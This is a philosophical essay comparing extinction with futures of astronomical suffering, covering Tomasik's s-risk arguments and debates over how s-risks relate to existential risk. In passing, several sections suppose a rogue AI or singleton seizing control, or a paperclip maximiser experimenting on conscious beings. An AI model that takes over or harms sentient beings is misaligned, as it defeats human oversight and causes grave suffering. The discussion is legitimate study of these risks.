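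Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, questions whether survival has this kind of impersonal value. Humanity will die out eventually, and he argues that from an impersonal standpoint it doesn't matter exactly when. People have good personal reasons to care, since they want successors who will remember them and carry on their work, much as they want children. He thinks this wish can be part of a good life, but like the wish for a child, it gives way when they expect the successors to suffer greatly. If Lenman is right, a million more years of human existence would not be an achievement that could offset a million years of torment.

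Cholbi objects that people with a wholly impersonal outlook, who care only about experiences and consequences, have at least as much reason as anyone else to hope that humanity continues after they die. That may well be true if they expect a good future, but if they expected nothing but agony, the same outlook would lead them to hope that humanity ends.

Considerations other than happiness can also count against survival. In a paper summarised by Queen's University, Owen Clifton points out that a dystopia might contain more net happiness than a utopia, perhaps because far more people live in it. Yet many people think giving up a utopian future would matter terribly but giving up a dystopian one would not. For them, a contented population under permanent mind control could be worse than extinction, however happy it was.

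The remaining reason to prefer a terrible future to extinction is the hope of recovery. This reason is strong when a regime might fall, because extinction would remove that chance. But the chance of recovery affects how good we should expect a future to be, while the four premises concern how it actually turns out. If the regime never falls, the hope may have comforted its victims without making their future any better.

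A future with 1 unit of happiness and 1,000 units of suffering is worth −999 on the total view, and even less if suffering is given more weight than happiness. It would rank level with extinction only if a unit of happiness counted a thousand times as much as a unit of suffering. The asymmetry doesn't make this future preferable to extinction either, because there is too little happiness to offset the suffering, and such a future would not satisfy Adams's loyalty or Lenman's wish for successors. Vinding holds that such hell scenarios are worth avoiding on all value systems. Mogensen, who is much less committed to a focus on suffering, agrees that any minimally plausible moral outlook must prefer extinction if a high enough proportion of future lives would be horrible.

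## Tomasik on astronomical future suffering

In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) asked whether humanity's spread through space was more likely to increase or reduce the suffering in the universe. He concluded that it would probably increase suffering on an enormous scale. He revised the essay several times, most recently in July 2019.

### A sum without happiness

Tomasik counts only suffering in his total, so colonising space makes the total worse if it causes more suffering than it relieves. In a footnote, he accepts that colonisation would plausibly increase happiness too, and that some people think this makes up for the extra suffering.

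Suppose extinction would leave one unit of suffering on Earth, all of it in wild animals. A future of space colonisation with 10 units of happiness and 4 of suffering would then contain three more units of suffering. By Tomasik's measure that future is worse than extinction, although on the total view it is far better. Population growth alone often increases total suffering. The world surely contains more headaches now than in 1800, when it had about an eighth as many people, but few would call the growth a disaster for that reason.

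Concluding that a future with more suffering is a worse one therefore requires a moral premise. Tomasik holds such a premise, estimating that about 90 per cent of his altruistic concern goes to reducing suffering, especially extreme suffering, and the rest to things like happiness, love and knowledge. His question also differs from Bostrom's because humanity need not lose its potential. The outcomes he feared, which later writers called s-risks, would include a flourishing galaxy with a miserable minority.

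### Who would be in charge

Tomasik doubts that humans, or beings with human values, would run a future in space, as people who look forward to one usually imagine. He starts from Bostrom's scenario in which fast-evolving digital minds outcompete everyone who spends resources on play or friendship. A singleton could stop the competition, but it might be an AI with a goal that people would find pointless, or a ruler who cared only about personal gain. Even well-meaning rulers would have to keep their values intact while repeatedly redesigning their own minds. Caspar Oesterheld suggested to Tomasik that a singleton fearing competition from aliens might also rush to build more powerful successors before it could check that they shared its goals.

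Human values would therefore control the future only if a singleton arose, its designers cared about those values, and it could preserve them. If each condition had a 70 per cent chance of being met given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be about 34 per cent. Tomasik gives no figures like these in the essay and says only that the probability may not be very large.

Tomasik disagrees with people who expect any sufficiently intelligent being, whoever built it, to discover the moral truth and act on it. He thinks there is probably no such truth. Even if there is, he argues, a superintelligence might understand it perfectly and not care, just as plenty of brilliant people know how much suffering meat production causes and eat meat anyway.

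### Wildlife on other planets

Tomasik expects new suffering even if people stay in control. He expects it among wild animals, simulated minds, and parts of computer programs, and from sources nobody has thought of yet. In each case he also looks for ways colonisation might reduce suffering.

Most wild animals die soon after birth, often painfully, so a new planet with life would probably contain a great deal of suffering. Colonists might create one by terraforming, which means changing a planet's atmosphere and climate until plants and perhaps animals can live there. They might also send microbes to distant planets and let life evolve from them, which is called directed panspermia. Tomasik (2014), in *Will Space Colonization Multiply Wild-Animal Suffering?*, cites Francis Crick and Leslie Orgel, who asked in 1973 whether aliens could have seeded the Earth this way. They calculated that a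 rocket travelling at a thousandth of the speed of light could have crossed the galaxy within 100 million years.

Some people would spread life to other planets on principle. Mautner, whose "panbiotic ethics" Tomasik discusses, wants to maximise the mass of living things multiplied by how long they live, measured in kilogram-years, though he adds that quality of life matters too. According to the Institute for Futures Studies' *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos*, a biocentrist would regard seeding dead planets as a duty because they value life in itself, while a welfarist would first ask how the creatures that evolved there would feel. *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation* adds that nobody who launched such a mission could expect to see the result, so its supporters have to appeal to something other than human wellbeing.

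Colonists might instead help animals that already live on other planets. David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to abolish suffering through biotechnology, calls such projects "cosmic rescue missions". Tomasik likes the idea but doubts that the good it did would outweigh the harm from terraforming and panspermia. Nobody has found any extraterrestrials, and most of those that exist may be the equivalent of bacteria or plants, which would not need rescuing. Environmentalists would probably want to leave alien habitats alone, and others would object to the cost.

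Spreading suffering through space looks easier than relieving it there. Life could probably survive on more planets than it has reached by itself, and Earth's animals, unlike the hypothetical aliens, are known to feel pain. A small capsule of microbes is also much simpler to build than a probe that can find and help suffering animals. Still, Tomasik doesn't expect biological wildlife to be the largest problem. Terraforming would take thousands of years, and he thought digital minds, which don't need breathable air, would arrive within a few hundred.

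### Simulated minds and suffering programs

A civilisation with enough computing power could simulate whole animals, including their brains. Scientists might rerun evolution on millions of imaginary planets to estimate how common different kinds of aliens are, or to study creatures that never existed. If the simulations were accurate, most of the simulated animals would also die young and in pain.

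Tomasik gives war as another motive. Some game-playing programs choose a move by playing out many possible continuations and comparing the results. The strategy game *Total War: Rome II* uses such a method, and its soldiers are too crude to feel anything. An AI planning a real war might need to predict how its opponents would think and react, and its simulated battles could then contain minds that suffered.

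Entertainment could have the same effect without anyone wanting it to. Tomasik imagines virtual worlds in which the monsters have minds as complex as those of real animals. He also imagines a simulated living room where a fly is caught in a spider's web in the corner, which the person using the program might never notice.

Human colonists might reduce suffering of this kind if aliens were already running cruel simulations and people could persuade or pay them to stop. Tomasik thinks humans are probably kinder than the average civilisation, because they seem more empathetic than most animals on Earth and because people tend to agree with the morals of the society that raised them. The second reason is weak, since aliens could say the same about their own society. He also warns that people would tend to simulate minds like their own, which are more likely to suffer in ways that people recognise.

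A "suffering subroutine" is a part of a larger program, and the part itself can suffer. Tomasik thinks that if an advanced AI relied on vast numbers of reinforcement learners that worked enough like the pain systems in animal brains, people might conclude that the learners suffered. Their owners might keep using them anyway because they were profitable. He thinks any advanced AI might find these programs useful, whoever built it. Humans could ask aliens to design gentler ones, but he calls this speculative.

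Tomasik admits that something unexpected may matter more than any of this. He does not find that reassuring, because most discoveries that would let people relieve suffering on a huge scale would also let them create it. He thinks that if somebody found an immense new source of computing power, most people would use it to run more minds, some of which might suffer terribly. For the same reason, he distrusts the argument that humanity should survive so that it can learn more and decide later.

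He does think one kind of discovery would mostly help. People might come to believe that ordinary physical processes contain suffering, and find ways to change those processes with little sacrifice by anyone. Tomasik gives perhaps a 10 per cent chance that, after enough reflection, he would come to hold such a broad view of suffering. If the universe is already full of suffering, a civilisation that spreads through it might be the only thing that can help. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, consider this possibility especially important for people who give priority to preventing suffering, since it gives them a reason to value humanity's survival.

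### The energy argument

Tomasik expects space colonization to increase suffering even if every planet within reach is full of miserable animals and the colonists are determined to help them. Life on a planet's surface uses only a tiny fraction of its star's energy. Colonists who captured more of that energy could run far more minds than the planet had supported. Unless those minds suffered very little, total suffering would increase.

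Rough figures show how strong this argument is. The Earth intercepts about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so a civilisation that used a tenth of the Sun's output for computing would have about 200 million times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Even if it first ended all animal suffering on the planet, it would still increase total suffering if its computers produced more than one 200-millionth as much suffering per unit of energy as the animals had.

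The argument fails if Pearce (2025) is right that computers cannot suffer. In *Darwinian Hellworlds and Cosmic Rescue Missions*, he calls digital computers "zombies". A conscious mind combines many separate sensations, such as a colour, a shape and a sound, into one experience. Pearce thinks this depends on quantum effects that the design of ordinary computers rules out, so even a perfect digital copy of a human brain would feel nothing.

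If Pearce is right, simulated animals and suffering subroutines are harmless, and colonisation could increase suffering mainly by spreading living things. Unfeeling machines could also carry out the rescue missions. Pearce thinks only AI could, because he considers human travel between the stars unrealistic. He leaves open how a machine that had never felt anything would recognise suffering.

Pearce calls his account of how minds combine sensations a testable conjecture, so it would be rash to rely on it before anyone has tested it. Tomasik judges whether something is conscious mainly by what it does, and much less by what it is made of. On that view, a simulated mouse that works the same way as a real one can suffer as a real one does. Someone who was 90 per cent sure that Pearce was right should cut their estimate of the expected suffering in computers to a tenth, but the amount left would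 still be astronomical. That person could reasonably think colonisation was unlikely to increase suffering and still consider the risk very serious.

Designed minds might also suffer less than evolved ones. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest that evolution made pain more intense than pleasure because an animal loses more from a fatal injury than it can gain from any single meal. Engineers would not have to copy that imbalance, and even a little concern for their programs might lead them to avoid it. This is some reason to worry less about worker programs, but not about realistic simulations of evolution, which would reproduce the imbalance.

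### Paperclips and pain

Tomasik thinks a real paperclip maximiser might produce a future that contains suffering, unlike the paperclip universe described earlier, in which nobody was left to suffer. A machine intelligent enough to take over the world would have reason to study science, and might experiment on conscious creatures. It would also need robots and programs, some of which might be able to suffer, to run its mines, factories and power stations.

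The machine might also prevent some suffering by destroying wild animals on other planets as it spread. It might create less suffering than humans would, especially if its goal was to minimise something, such as cancer or deaths. Tomasik doubts that a less intelligent machine that only made paperclips could wipe out humanity.

Tomasik has put the chance that AI under human control would lead to less suffering than uncontrolled AI at only 52 per cent. Elsewhere he warns that an AI with almost the right goals could be worse than one with very different goals.

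### How much future people will care

Tomasik's critics mostly expect future people to be kinder, or at least to have less reason to be cruel. *An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good* argues that people are generally lazy rather than evil. They cause suffering when that is the easiest way to get what they want, and the most efficient solutions don't seem to involve suffering. Cultured meat is a plausible example, since if it became cheaper than meat from animals, factory farming might disappear without anyone becoming more compassionate.

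The argument is weaker when the suffering is part of what someone wants to produce. For example, a biologist who wants an accurate simulation of a rainforest cannot leave out the starving animals. The argument also assumes that suffering has no use in the most efficient programs, which Tomasik questions in the case of reinforcement learners.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect future agents to spend far more on deliberately creating happiness than on deliberately creating misery. Those agents might want what present people would want after careful reflection, or the opposite, or something unrelated. Exact opposites should be rare, they argue, because there are so many other things to want. A paperclip maximiser, for instance, is not specifically opposed to people being happy.

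That may give a classical utilitarian good reason for hope, but it does little to lower the total suffering Tomasik expects, since creating a happy mind doesn't remove an unhappy one. Nobody has to want suffering in his scenarios, either. The animals in a terraformed valley and the losing soldiers in a simulated battle would suffer as a side effect, as chickens in factory farms do now. Brauner and Grosse-Holz agree that many of the best-known risks of future suffering are side effects, and that indifference could be devastating.

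They also cite Paul Christiano's argument that competition favours patience more than selfishness. An altruist who cares about the distant future has as much reason to gather power now as an egoist does, so altruism needn't die out. Tomasik accepts the logic but doubts that patient altruists will outcompete governments and companies with shorter horizons. He replies that humane values have only mild control today, and that it would be surprising if they had much more in the far future.

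Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, points out that fanatics can be patient too, and tests Christiano's argument with an equation from evolutionary game theory:

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(*f* − *m*).

Here *x* is a group's share of the population, *f* is the rate at which its values spread, and *m* is the population's average rate. A group's share grows only while its values spread faster than average. In Crawford's example, people with good long-term values start at 1 per cent of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5. Fanatics start at 0.2 per cent and spread at 1.8, and everyone else spreads at 1. The first group rises to just over 20 per cent, then shrinks as the fanatics overtake it. Crawford concedes that fanatics are unlikely to keep such an advantage permanently. The example shows only that patience does not guarantee a good outcome. Crawford remains deeply uncertain,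 and that uncertainty should also make people wary of Tomasik's estimates.

Buhler (2023) gives a more specific reason for pessimism in *Why we may expect our successors not to care about suffering*. Colonists who want to avoid causing suffering sometimes have to expand more slowly than colonists who don't care about it, so those who don't care may end up with more of the universe. How much this matters depends on how large the difference in speed is. Carl Shulman, whom Brauner and Grosse-Holz cite, thinks that colonists who wanted to create something of value would be only very slightly slower than those who cared about nothing but expansion.

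One also can't infer much from people's existing agreement about many good things. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, health, wealth and autonomy are useful for almost any purpose, so people with very different ultimate values can all want them. They might stop agreeing once they had enough of all three.

### Two estimates

Tomasik estimates a probability of about 70 per cent that space colonisation would cause more suffering than it reduces. His estimate does not account for any agreements people might make to limit the suffering. He describes most of his probabilities on such subjects as quick guesses.

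People have confused this estimate with the probability that future suffering will outweigh happiness. *My beliefs*, a list by the classical utilitarian Pablo Stafforini, shows his answer beside Tomasik's to the question whether human-inspired colonisation would "cause net suffering". Tomasik's answer was 71 per cent and Stafforini's was 1 per cent. But Stafforini took the question to mean whether there would be more suffering than happiness. He thought it 99 per cent likely that suffering would increase, so he was more pessimistic than Tomasik on the question Tomasik was answering. Stafforini later said that he no longer endorsed either figure, and *My beliefs, updated* gives 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

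Tomasik has since also answered Stafforini's version. He put the chance that colonisation would create more suffering than happiness, as a typical classical utilitarian would measure them, at slightly below 50 per cent. He saw no strong reason for a random collection of minds to contain more of one than the other. Altruistic or fairly equal societies might be happy on the whole, but history has many examples of a powerful few oppressing everyone else. He added that a few extreme scenarios might dominate the expected value, and that very good ones were plausibly more likely than very bad ones.

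The two estimates are compatible because a future with 10 units of happiness and 4 of suffering counts towards the 70 per cent but not towards the figure just under 50. Someone who accepts everything Tomasik says about simulations and wildlife can therefore still favour colonisation if they give happiness enough weight.

### If aliens would come instead

Someone who wants to minimise suffering might prefer that humans colonise our region of the universe if crueller aliens would otherwise do so. Tomasik tests this by supposing that colonisation guided by humane values is worth −0.5 and any other colonisation is worth −1. Let *P* be the probability that aliens would colonise the region if Earth did not.

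If humane values were certain to stay in control, Earth should colonise when −0.5 > −*P*, which means when *P* is above 0.5. But humane values might lose control to a rogue AI or to ruthless competitors. Tomasik supposes that this has a probability of 0.5, although he suspects that it is higher because dominant powers on Earth have fallen so often. The expected value of colonisation from Earth is then

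0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.75,

and Earth should colonise only if *P* is above 0.75. If the chance of losing control were 0.8, *P* would have to be above 0.9. Tomasik finds it hard to be even 75 per cent confident that aliens would come, given how little anyone knows about why none have appeared so far.

He then lets a rogue AI's colonisation have a different value, *H*, and assumes that aliens are as likely as humans to lose control to one. Keeping that chance at 0.5, Earth should colonise if

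0.5*H* − 0.25 > *P*(0.5*H* − 0.5).

Doubling both sides and dividing by *H* − 1, which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

*P* > (*H* − 0.5)/(*H* − 1).

Tomasik calls *H* the "expected harm", but *H* enters the formula as a value, so it must be zero or negative. Entering a harm of 5 as +5 would give a threshold of 1.125, which no probability can exceed.

| Value of a rogue AI's colonisation (*H*) | Earth should colonise if *P* is above |
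|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 |
| −1 | 0.75 |
| −5 | 0.92 |
| −10 | 0.95 |

The threshold rises because a terrible rogue AI makes the difference between kind humans and ordinary aliens less important. Whether anybody colonises the region at all then matters most, and colonisation from Earth guarantees that somebody does. Even if a rogue AI caused no suffering, Tomasik would want at least an even chance that aliens were coming.

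The results depend heavily on the −0.5, which he chose only for illustration. If humane colonists relieved more suffering than they caused, and so were worth +0.5, the expected value of colonisation from Earth in the first calculation would be −0.25, and *P* would only have to exceed 0.25. But if aliens arrived billions of years later, the expansion of the universe would have put many galaxies out of their reach. If they therefore caused half as much suffering, and humane colonists were still worth −0.5, *P* would have to exceed 1.5, so no probability of aliens could justify colonising first.

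Brauner and Grosse-Holz would raise *P*, because another intelligent species might evolve on Earth after humanity died out. If aliens and an Earthly successor each had an independent 50 per cent chance of colonising the region, the chance that at least one did would be 75 per cent, which is Tomasik's threshold. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also expect human colonists to be better than the alternatives by the standards people would hold after reflection, since those standards probably depend on human culture and brains. They conclude that people who expect human colonisation to be bad should view preventing extinction considerably less negatively.

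Tomasik is less sure that humans would be the better colonists. Minds that people create might be more familiar, and so contain more of what people count as suffering. He presents the calculation mainly as a reason to be uncertain whether colonisation would be good or bad.

### Why Tomasik wants to cooperate

In 2013 Tomasik wrote in an online discussion that if he had a button to stop humanity's descendants from colonising the galaxy, and had to decide at once, he would press it. But he argues against trying to stop colonisation by other means, because somebody will probably go on developing the technology whatever its opponents do, and those who develop it will end up with most of the power. He adds that they will also tend to be people who want to colonise space.

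Tomasik therefore proposes a bargain. People who worry about suffering would let others colonise space, and the colonists would take precautions in return, such as not spreading wildlife and not running simulations that contain suffering. To illustrate his comparison with hypothetical numbers, suppose that resistance has a 1 per cent chance of preventing all the suffering, while cooperation has a 20 per cent chance of preventing a fifth of it. Resistance then prevents 1 per cent of the suffering in expectation, and cooperation 4 per cent. Cooperation also turns out well if he is wrong about colonisation, and he puts the chance of that at about 30 per cent.

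Some bargains would be possible now. If one group is paying to promote colonisation and another is paying to oppose it, both could stop and give the money to a project they agree on. Tomasik compares the situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating once but both do better over time if they cooperate. In Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments of this game, the most successful strategies never cheated first. Tomasik concludes that opponents of suffering shouldn't cheat first either, though they might stop cooperating for a while if the other side ignored their concerns.

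Tomasik also considers reputation. Most people already want to prevent suffering, and he fears that hostility could make "suffering reducers" a term of abuse, much as the violence of a few activists has damaged the image of animal protection. When Shulman urged him to consider cooperating with people who have other values, Tomasik resisted at first but later changed his mind.

It is harder to say whether cooperation should extend to preventing extinction. In the 2013 discussion, Tomasik tried to calculate the value of preventing nuclear war. He valued bad colonisation at −1 and good colonisation at +1, with chances of 70 and 30 per cent, which gives an expected value of −0.4. He then supposed that preventing nuclear war removes a 0.4 per cent chance that technology will stop for good. This makes colonisation more likely, for an expected harm of 0.4 × 0.004 = 0.0016. But it also removes a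 16 per cent chance of a war from which civilisation would recover, perhaps with harsher values. If avoiding that war makes the future 5 per cent less barbaric, and colonisation has a 20 per cent chance, the expected benefit is also 0.16 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0016.

The cost and the benefit cancel out, and Tomasik admitted that he chose the numbers to make them do so. The numbers also slightly favour peacemaking, because the 5 per cent is a share of a full unit of suffering. If it were a share of the expected −0.4, the benefit would be only 0.00064. In an update dated 19 March 2013, he wrote that he had become less convinced by his argument and more worried that work against extinction was increasing suffering. In his main essay, he advises people who share his concerns to work on making a future in space more humane if it happens, and to leave the work of ensuring that future to others.

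## Where suffering risk and existential risk overlap and part

Tomasik called his subject "risks of astronomical future suffering". It became a technical term through the Center on Long-Term Risk's essay *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor. They shortened "suffering risks" to "s-risks" to match "x-risks", the usual abbreviation for existential risks. In a footnote, they credit Tomasik with having "essentially coined" the term and also mention Bostrom's "hyper-existential catastrophe".

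The terms "s-risk" and "hyper-existential catastrophe" often apply to the same futures, but they differ in meaning, which a reader of the footnote might miss. An s-risk requires only an enormous amount of suffering, whatever else the future contains, while a hyper-existential catastrophe has to be much worse than extinction. Writers also disagree about whether every s-risk is an existential risk. The answer depends on what counts as humanity's potential and on which of two definitions of "s-risk" they use.

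### Past suffering and expected suffering

Under the older definition, which compares the future with the past, an s-risk is a risk of astronomical suffering, far more than has occurred in Earth's whole history. Daniel (2017) used this definition in *S-risks*, a talk at an effective altruism conference in Boston, but specified that the suffering must be severe. Sotala and Gloor (2017) did the same in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, and argued that s-risks are comparable to extinction risks in severity and probability. The Center for Reducing Suffering, another research group, similarly describes suffering far beyond anything in history "that we know of".

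Past suffering is a fixed standard, but nobody knows how much of it there has been. Animals have lived on Earth for more than half a billion years. If insects can suffer, even a very long human tyranny might add little to the total, but if only mammals and birds can, the same tyranny might cause more suffering than all of history before it.

The centre later changed the standard. Althaus and Gloor's essay now defines s-risks as risks of events that bring about suffering "in cosmically significant amounts", meaning significant relative to expected future suffering. The expected amount is an average over possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose one possible future has a 1 per cent chance of occurring and contains 100,000 units of suffering, while every other contains 10. The expected amount is about 1,010 units. The worst future contains about a hundred times that much, so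 the risk of it is clearly an s-risk.

Anthony DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2023) limits the average to suffering that Earth-originating intelligent life may be able to influence. Without that limit, suffering in unreachable galaxies might make all the suffering within reach look insignificant.

Gloor explained the change in 2022, in the discussion of MichaelA's *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* (2020). Under the older definition, a galaxy-wide utopia in which people still had occasional headaches could count as an s-risk. Suppose 10<sup>30</sup> people live there over its history, and each has a hundred headaches. Even if it took a billion headaches to equal one lifetime of agony, all those headaches would equal 10<sup>23</sup> such lifetimes, about a trillion times the number of people who have ever lived.

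Calling this utopia an s-risk seemed to imply that somebody ought to prevent it. Nobody at the centre had meant that, but people had told its researchers for years that the definition was off-putting. Gloor also worried that if the term covered problems that even strongly suffering-focused people would not prioritise, s-risks in general might come to seem unimportant.

Daniel's word "severe" already excludes the headaches, but the two definitions also differ when the suffering is severe. Althaus and Gloor describe an event that creates 10<sup>25</sup> unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10<sup>35</sup> happy ones. The unhappy beings outnumber all the people who have ever lived by about a hundred trillion to one. If they are in agony all their lives, the event meets the older definition, unless animals have already suffered on a similar scale.

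If there is also a 1 per cent chance of a future with 10<sup>35</sup> beings in agony, the expected number of victims is about 10<sup>33</sup>, and 10<sup>25</sup> is only a hundred-millionth of that. For the 10<sup>25</sup> to make up even a tenth of the expected total, the chance of that future would have to be no more than about one in a billion. Althaus and Gloor call their event an s-risk without giving any such probability. Their example therefore fits the older definition better than the one now in the same essay.

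Under the later definition, an event can also stop being an s-risk even though nothing about it has changed. If people discovered that a far larger hell was possible, expected suffering would rise, and smaller hells might no longer be significant in comparison. That makes sense for a research group deciding what to work on, but it is awkward in a name for a kind of outcome, since the victims of the smaller hell would suffer just as much as before.

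The definition works only if "significant relative to" means comparing the total suffering in an event with the expected amount, rather than measuring how much the event would raise that amount. Otherwise, if a galaxy of torture were certain to come about, its suffering would already be included in the expected amount, and the event would not count, though it obviously should.

### Subclass or separate class

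Daniel used Bostrom's chart of scope and severity to introduce s-risks as a subclass of existential risks. Extinction would remove everything valuable from humanity's future, while an s-risk would also add something terrible and could affect sentient beings throughout the universe. He therefore called s-risks the worst existential risks, with the greatest possible scope and severity.

In the talk, Daniel illustrates severity with an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*. A man called Matt has to persuade Greta, a human mind copied onto a small computer, to run her owner's home. When she refuses, he speeds up time for her, so that she endures months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. Greta's suffering alone would not be an s-risk, but similar suffering across a vast population of such minds would be. Daniel also compares the severity to that of factory farming,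 arguing that a hen in a battery cage has a life so bad that it would be better not to bring her into existence.

The transcript of Daniel's talk, *Why S-risks are the worst existential risks, and how to prevent them*, presents s-risks as a subclass of existential risks, with no exceptions. The written version has included an exception since June 2019. If humanity's full potential could involve astronomical suffering, as in a universe that is three-quarters happy and one-quarter miserable, some s-risks might not be existential risks.

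Others have kept the simpler classification. In *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)* on LessWrong, ignoranceprior, Bensinger and eFish count s-risks as existential risks under Bostrom's original definition because they threaten to curtail humanity's potential permanently and drastically. They find the category a useful reminder that some existential risks are frightening because of the bad experiences they would cause as well as the good ones they would prevent. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), calls s-risks "a special class of existential risks".

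Althaus and Gloor would keep "existential risk" for "mere" extinction or the failure to reach humanity's potential, and use "suffering risk" for events that lead to vast suffering. They call Bostrom's definition "unfortunate" because it lumps all of these together. They point out that many value systems do not regard extinction as the worst possible outcome.

This objection is not really a reply to Daniel. Bostrom's definition can only lump hells together with extinction if it covers hells, and a permanent galaxy of torture plainly curtails humanity's potential. Someone who wants to prevent existential catastrophes in Bostrom's sense already has a reason to prevent that one. Althaus and Gloor have a stronger case when they complain about how people use the term. In 2016 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk described itself as studying "human extinction-level risks", and a reader who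 took the two phrases as synonyms would not think of hells at all. Daniel had also noticed people using the term this way.

The subclass claim fails for a different reason. Among 10<sup>35</sup> happy beings, 10<sup>25</sup> unhappy ones are one in ten billion, the same proportion as in Parfit's case of the several planets. If each miserable life is as bad as a happy one is good, replacing all the misery with happiness would improve the future by one part in five billion, so the misery is hardly a drastic loss of potential. Althaus and Gloor call the event an existential risk only in a "rather weak sense", because the unhappy beings could have been happy too.

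Bostrom's chart doesn't support the claim either. Its widest category, pan-generational scope, is for harms that affect all or almost all future generations. In this future the victims are numerous, but nearly every member of every generation is unharmed. Daniel infers the greatest possible scope from the huge number of victims, but in a large enough population that number can be a small fraction of the total.

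The universe that is one-quarter miserable is harder to classify. Suppose a wholly happy universe is worth 1, extinction is worth 0, and the suffering is as intense as the happiness. At an exchange rate of 1, where suffering counts as much as happiness, the mixed universe is worth 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, which Bostrom might well call a success. At a rate of 3, it is worth 0.75 − 0.75 = 0, which is no better than extinction. At any higher rate, it is worse than extinction. Depending on the rate, a universe with the same astronomical amount of suffering could be a reasonable success, an existential catastrophe or a hyper-existential one.

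MichaelA, a contributor to the EA Forum, draws suffering risks (s-risks) and existential risks as overlapping circles, and considers it a mistake to separate them entirely or to put one inside the other. MichaelA adds that this picture might be wrong for someone whose ethics focus strongly enough on suffering. That person might hold that humanity fulfils its potential only if it eliminates nearly all suffering, in which case any permanent s-risk would be an existential risk.

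Daniel's claim is most plausible for people with suffering-focused values, while the separation Althaus and Gloor want is clearest on the total view, where a galaxy can come close to its full potential and still contain 10<sup>25</sup> victims. Yet all three wrote for an institute committed to suffering-focused ethics.

A reader of MichaelA's article asked why it counts a decision to lock in vast nonhuman suffering as a failure of humanity's potential. MichaelA replied that potential means the possibility of a future close to the best possible one, and that a future with astronomical suffering is quite likely to fall short of that. On the total view, whether it does depends on how large the suffering is relative to the future's total value, since a future that falls short of the best by one part in five billion is still very close to it.

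### Six cases

The table uses the total view unless it states otherwise.

| Case | Existential? | Suffering? | Hyper-existential? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painless extinction | Yes, if premature | No, unless humanity would have relieved vast suffering elsewhere | No |
| A rich future of unconscious machines | Yes | No | No |
| 10<sup>25</sup> unhappy beings among 10<sup>35</sup> happy ones | No | Yes on the older definition; on the later one it depends on expected suffering | No, unless the exchange rate is above ten billion |
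| A permanent torture regime | Yes | Yes, if it spreads through space or runs on computers | Yes |
| Suffering caused by aliens that humanity could have prevented | Only if preventing it was most of humanity's potential | Yes | No |
| A permanent great evil that is not suffering | Yes, if little of value remains | No | Yes, for anyone who thinks it much worse than extinction |

If the torture regime never left Earth, it might not be an s-risk on the later definition, which requires the suffering to be significant relative to expected suffering. Eight billion people in torment for a billion years would be a hyper-existential catastrophe by any reasonable standard, but a spacefaring civilisation could produce far more suffering. If people gave even a slight probability to torment across the galaxy, expected suffering could be so high that the regime on Earth would not be significant relative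 to it.

ignoranceprior and colleagues are unsure whether every hyperexistential risk is an s-risk. The regime on Earth suggests that the answer is no, and the last row of the table gives another reason. If contentment under permanent mind control is much worse than extinction, it is hyper-existential although nobody suffers. They also think that arguably all s-risks are hyperexistential, since a universe of severe suffering would be worse than death. The 10<sup>25</sup> beings are a counterexample on the older definition, because nearly everyone else in their universe is happy.

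Extinction and astronomical suffering can also occur together. One of the LessWrong examples is an AI that wipes out humanity and then simulates many alien civilisations full of suffering. This is an existential catastrophe because humanity is gone. It also involves astronomical suffering, and it is a hyper-existential catastrophe because the simulations make it far worse than an extinction that leaves nobody to suffer.

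Suppose aliens are going to torture 10<sup>30</sup> of their own kind, and humanity could grow powerful enough to stop them. If humanity dies out first, nobody stops them. MichaelA notes that human extinction could be a suffering catastrophe if humans would have been able to prevent or greatly reduce suffering elsewhere. On this view, even a painless extinction can be a suffering catastrophe, because it can leave astronomical suffering unprevented.

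The outcome still cannot be hyper-existential, because the aliens' victims would also suffer if humanity went extinct. Suppose humanity survives, stays at home and lives happily without helping them. The victims suffer just as they would have if humanity had died out, but some happy people also exist, so the outcome is better than extinction. Comparing outcomes with extinction therefore identifies the suffering that humanity creates but not the suffering it fails to stop. Bostrom's concept of existential risk can cover this failure if rescuing the victims is part of humanity's potential. The later definition of an s-risk covers it directly, because humanity could have influenced the suffering.

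### A share of the good and an amount of the bad

Existential risk concerns the share of humanity's potential that is lost, while Tomasik is concerned with the total amount of suffering. If humanity settled a galaxy and achieved nine-tenths of what was possible, but the galaxy contained 10<sup>25</sup> beings in agony, settling a second galaxy with the same result would double the number of victims and leave the share unchanged. The later definition of an s-risk uses a ratio again, but the denominator is expected suffering instead of the good that humanity could have had.

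Judging how much potential a future wastes also requires a view about what makes a future good, whereas judging how much suffering it contains requires a view about which things can suffer and how intensely. A devout believer and a utilitarian may disagree about whether a secular galaxy wastes its potential, yet agree on how much suffering it contains. Tomasik and Pearce both want to abolish suffering, but they would disagree about whether a galaxy of computers could contain any, because Pearce thinks computers feel nothing.

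### Whose experience counts

Bostrom's concept of existential risk concerns humanity's future, and it covers other creatures insofar as a good future for humanity includes treating them well. An s-risk can involve any being that suffers, even if humans are unharmed and unaware of it. Daniel imagines that the first artificial minds able to suffer may be "voiceless", without language to complain, so their makers could create enormous numbers of them and never notice the suffering. As MichaelA points out, a suffering catastrophe need not cause a sudden rise in deaths or any economic damage, in which case ordinary records of disasters would not reveal it.

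The difference is even greater for a rich civilisation of unconscious machines. Bostrom considers it a disaster because there is nobody to enjoy it. If suffering is all that counts, it is about as good as a future can be, provided the machines have not left suffering animals behind.

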